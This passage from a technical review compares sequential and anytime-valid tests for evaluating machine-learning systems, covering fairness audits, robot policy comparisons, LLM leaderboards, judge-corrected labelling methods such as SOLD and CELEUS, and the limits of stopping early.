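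At a given false-alarm rate, betting almost always stopped soonest. The uncorrected test was occasionally faster, but only at settings where it raised an alarm in more than half of the audits of fair models, which made it unusable. The corrected test is a legitimate rival but a weak one, because with α at 5% it tests the fifth batch at 0.16% and the tenth at 0.005%, and it ignores data from earlier batches. A group sequential design would have been much harder to beat. Chugg and colleagues wanted to persuade fairness researchers to give up fixed-sample tests, and left comparisons with other sequential tests to earlier work.

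Their experiment with a changing model is more convincing. After 400 predictions from a fair model, they switched to an unfair one. Betting again did better than the corrected permutation test, whose false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10%, the highest α they tried. Planning the batches better would not have solved this problem, because a permutation test assumes exchangeable data and a change of model breaks that assumption.

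### Robot policies

Robot trials are expensive because a person has to reset the scene each time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared pairs of policies, the trained controllers that turn camera images into movements. Each trial ends in success or failure, and the null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one. They tried three sequential tests:

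- **Betting:** an anytime-valid test for comparing two success rates, with no maximum number of trials.
- **Lai:** an older test with a fixed maximum, which treats the average success rates as normally distributed.
- **STEP:** their own test, which also has a fixed maximum but uses exact probabilities.

The table shows how many trials per policy each test needed. The last column is for Wald's test given the true success rates, which no real evaluator would know. The error limit was 5% for the physical robots and 1% for the three simulated tasks.

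| Task | Success rates | Betting | Lai | STEP | Wald, rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 20 | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | undecided at 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 33 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 192 | 125 | 131 | 128 |
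| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 329 | 417 | 225 | 135 |

Each number comes from one recorded sequence of trials, so a difference between 19 and 20 isn't meaningful. The larger differences agree with a simulation of 45 pairs of success rates, which ran 5,000 streams of at most 500 trials for each pair. All the tests stopped at about the same time when the rates were 30 points apart, but betting had clearly less power than STEP when they were 10 points apart.

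STEP beats betting on the harder tasks because it plans for a known last trial. Before the evaluation starts, a computer works out the stopping rule in three steps:

1. Spread the error limit evenly over the maximum number of trials N, so that the test may use at most α × n/N by trial n.
2. For each n, calculate how likely every pair of success counts is if the two policies are equally good. Repeat this for a range of common success rates.
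3. Mark as many pairs of counts as possible as reasons to stop, while keeping the false-alarm probability within the amount released so far for every common rate.

By the last trial, STEP has used nearly all of its error limit. The betting test reserves part of its limit for later trials, as in the theoretical comparison, and its false-alarm rate in the simulation stayed well below 5%. The betting test also has to estimate the success rates as the trials proceed.

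STEP spreads its allowed error evenly across the maximum number of trials, which delays stopping on easy tasks. With a maximum of 500 trials, it is allowed only a 0.13% chance of error by trial 13. When Snyder and colleagues raised the maximum from 50 to 500, STEP stopped at trial 13 instead of trial 8 on the spill task, while betting stopped at trial 7 in both cases. Betting can also handle partial scores, whereas STEP works only for success-or-failure results.

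The batch test in this study was Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, and Snyder and colleagues ran it again after every trial. It broke the 5% limit, as any such test would, so the result says nothing about Barnard's test used once. They also point out that the three simulated tasks needed far fewer than the 500 recorded trials each. For a fairer comparison, suppose an evaluator had guessed the success rates correctly and planned a fixed-sample test with 90% power for each task. The three tests would have needed roughly 600 to 700 trials per policy in total. Betting needed 554 and STEP 392. Compared with the 1,500 recorded trials, betting seems to save 63%, but compared with good planning it saves perhaps 10% to 20%. (The evaluator would have had to know that one task needed about 50 trials and another more than 300.)

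### Leaderboards

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, replayed the results of 206 vision-language models on about 14,400 questions from the Open VLM Leaderboard. They used a group sequential test with Pocock's thresholds, which involves no betting, and checked it after every 100 questions.

The best-known figure is an 80% reduction in computation for a team that accepts a margin of ±2.5 points around a model's score. A margin of ±2 points needs about 30% of the questions, and ±1.5 points needs about half. These savings come from accepting a less precise score. The number of questions needed for a given margin varies only moderately between models, so a team can estimate it before testing begins. Scoring a random fifth of the benchmark once would give a margin narrower than ±2.5 points, because the interval would not have to allow for repeated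 checks of the results.

The number of questions needed to compare two models depends on the gap between them, which is unknown in advance. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, the sequential test usually stopped before using 40% of the benchmark. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically ran to the end. It separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. That comparison unfairly favors the sequential test, which could use up to twelve times as many questions. Arviv and colleagues note that the fixed-sample test is more powerful per question.

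Early stopping helped most clearly in a search for promising models among a large group. Estimating every score to within ±2 points took 50% of the questions. Also dropping each model that scored below 60 points cut this to 30%, and 86 models left the evaluation early. A fixed sample cannot save questions this way, because nobody knows beforehand which models are weak.

Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents a method that does, called SERPANT. People vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer, and SERPANT runs an e-process for every pair of models while limiting the probability of even one false claim about their order. It uses earlier results to choose the next pair, as in a tournament. It can therefore need fewer votes, both by stopping early and by collecting fewer votes on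 uninformative pairs.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true labels

A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but its judgements may be wrong. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method that combines such a judge with a small number of human labels to decide whether an update has made a model better.

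The outcome Y of a prompt is 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average of Y over all prompts is the change in accuracy. To test whether this change is greater than a tolerance δ, SOLD works as follows:

1. The judge estimates the probabilities of the three outcomes for every prompt. These give a predicted outcome m for each prompt and a predicted change μ, the average of all the m.
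2. SOLD draws one prompt at random. Some prompts are more likely to come up than others, and r is a prompt's chance divided by its chance under uniform sampling.
3. A person labels the prompt, which reveals Y. The corrected estimate is Z = μ + (Y − m)/r.
4. The wealth changes by the factor 1 + λ(Z − δ).

Suppose the judge predicts a change of μ = 0.08, and SOLD draws a prompt with m = 0.6 and r = 2. If only the new version is right, Z = 0.08 + 0.4/2 = 0.28. If only the old version is right, Z = 0.08 − 1.6/2 = −0.72.

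The expected value of the correction (Y − m)/r is the judge's average error, so the expected value of Z is the true change however bad the judge is. A poor judge does not cause more false alarms, but it makes Z vary more, so the bets must be smaller and the test needs more labels. SOLD runs four such tests on the same labels, so it can also conclude that the update made the model worse or that the change is within ±δ. Each test must reach a wealth of 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level.

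### Which prompts should people label?

Neyman allocation favors labeling the prompts about which the judge is least certain, selecting each with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its predicted outcome. It gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels, but it can perform very badly in a betting test.

Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly, so m is about 0.985. Neyman allocation rarely selects this prompt. If r is 0.1 and the judge is completely wrong, the correction is −1.985/0.1, or about −20. The bettor must be able to survive this result, so λ cannot exceed about 0.05, even if the result never occurs. With r = 1, λ could be ten times as large. SOLD therefore gives every prompt a minimum chance of selection, proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Above that minimum, it chooses the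 probabilities that make the wealth grow fastest.

Hsu and Shekhar found a similar problem in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used the results of earlier models to predict which of 500 benchmark questions a new model would answer correctly, then chose questions expected to make the test's wealth grow quickly. Some questions had a very small chance of selection, which kept the bets small. The betting test did much worse with this rule than with uniform sampling, even when it was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. A second kind of test, based on likelihood ratios, was usually faster with perfect predictions, but wrong predictions harmed its performance more. With realistic predictions, no rule was best in every setting, and betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all of them. The experiments used only synthetic data and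 had no fixed-sample baseline.

### How many labels the judge saves

Zhou and colleagues tested SOLD in simulations with 3,000 prompts and on two sets of real answers. One set came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and covered four updates, such as the one from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did not see the answer key. The table shows the average number of labels relative to SOLD.

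| How the method chooses prompts | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly, without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Uniformly, with the judge's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half uniformly, half by Neyman allocation | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows differ only in the judge's correction, which saved about 53% of the labels in the simulations and 75% on MMLU-Pro. SOLD's choice of prompts saved a further 14% and 26%. On EVOUNA, a collection of human-marked answers from question-answering systems, uniform sampling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD.

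All the methods in the table can stop early, so none of these savings comes from early stopping. A batch evaluation can also use the judge's correction, which statisticians first developed for fixed samples under the name prediction-powered inference.

In the hardest simulated case, the true change was 7 points, the tolerance was 5, and the judge was 99.9% accurate. SOLD needed 518 labels, and uniform betting without the judge needed about 1,865. A fixed sample of about 1,600 labels, also without the judge, would have had 90% power at the same error limit. Sequential testing alone therefore saved no labels in this case, and the whole gain came from the judge and the choice of prompts.

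The savings on MMLU-Pro also depended on a judge far stronger than the models under test. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that this kind of correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A developer testing its best model may not have a more accurate judge.

### Certified scores

*CELEUS* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the score of a single model. It labels cases until the anytime-valid 95% confidence interval narrows to 5 points. Smaller language models supply the predictions. The table shows the median number of labels for three tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2), answering exam questions (MMLU) and sorting news articles by topic (AG News). The last row gives the calculated number of labels for an ordinary interval of the same width.

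| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting, uniform sampling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without predictions or case selection | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| Fixed random sample | at most about 1,540 | at most about 1,540 | at most about 1,540 |

CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard betting. The method in the second row, which uses neither predictions nor case selection, achieved 62% to 82% of that saving. It samples uniformly, as standard betting does, so the difference between the two must come from how they construct their intervals, and standard betting may have been a weak baseline. Predictions and case selection together saved another 18% to 37%.

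The fixed sample needs fewer labels than any of them. For pass/fail marks, an ordinary 95% interval is widest at a failure rate of 50%, where about 1,540 labels narrow it to 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation but usually gives a wider interval than necessary, requires 2,952 labels for the same width. An evaluator who only wants an interval of a certain width therefore needs fewer labels with a batch planned in advance. CELEUS is useful if the evaluator might stop for other reasons, such as a score that is already clearly too low.

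Checking results early with the wrong method is still unreliable. In a simulation, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the cases as results come in, missed the true score 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Intervals from CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time.

### Where stopping early saves little

Close comparisons need many cases under any method. The two carrot experiments with physical robots had gaps of 9 and 8 points, and both were undecided after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling them would take at most about 500, and a fixed-sample test for the 9-point gap would need about 490. In four of the EVOUNA comparisons, the true change exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Labelling every question on which the two versions gave different answers would have taken just 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD. The survey *Are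 We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that close models may require almost the full benchmark. It adds that fixed-budget methods, which concentrate tests on the likely winners, redistribute the testing effort instead of reducing it.

A team can use fewer questions by deciding which differences are too small to matter. When Arviv and colleagues counted two models as equivalent if their scores were within 2 points, their test needed far fewer questions for pairs with almost identical scores.

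Saving labels is also pointless when a program can mark the answers. MMLU-Pro comes with an answer key, so marking an answer takes almost no work once the model has given it. The main expense is running the model, and SOLD does not reduce it, because both versions must answer every prompt before the judge can compare them. CELEUS likewise runs the model on the entire pool of cases before it selects any for labelling. Both methods are useful when a doctor or another expert has to mark each answer.

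Most of these studies replayed recorded results, so their savings are hypothetical. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), which compares small language models on a sentence-completion benchmark, acknowledges that the models had already processed all the questions. In a live evaluation, the saving also depends on how many cases run at once. Robot trials usually run one after another, so stopping at trial 20 instead of trial 50 saves 30 trials. But a language model can answer hundreds of questions in parallel. If a team sends 500 prompts together, a betting test that reaches its threshold at the 74th answer saves nothing, because the team has already paid for the other 426. Sending the prompts in groups of 100 would save up to 400 answers but take longer if the test has to continue.

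Human labelling has the same limitation. SOLD updates its choice of prompts after each label, which suits a single expert. If ten people label at the same time, nine of them start on prompts that SOLD chose without the latest results. Their labels are still valid evidence as long as they enter the test in the order SOLD drew the prompts, but the test loses some of the benefit of choosing prompts adaptively.
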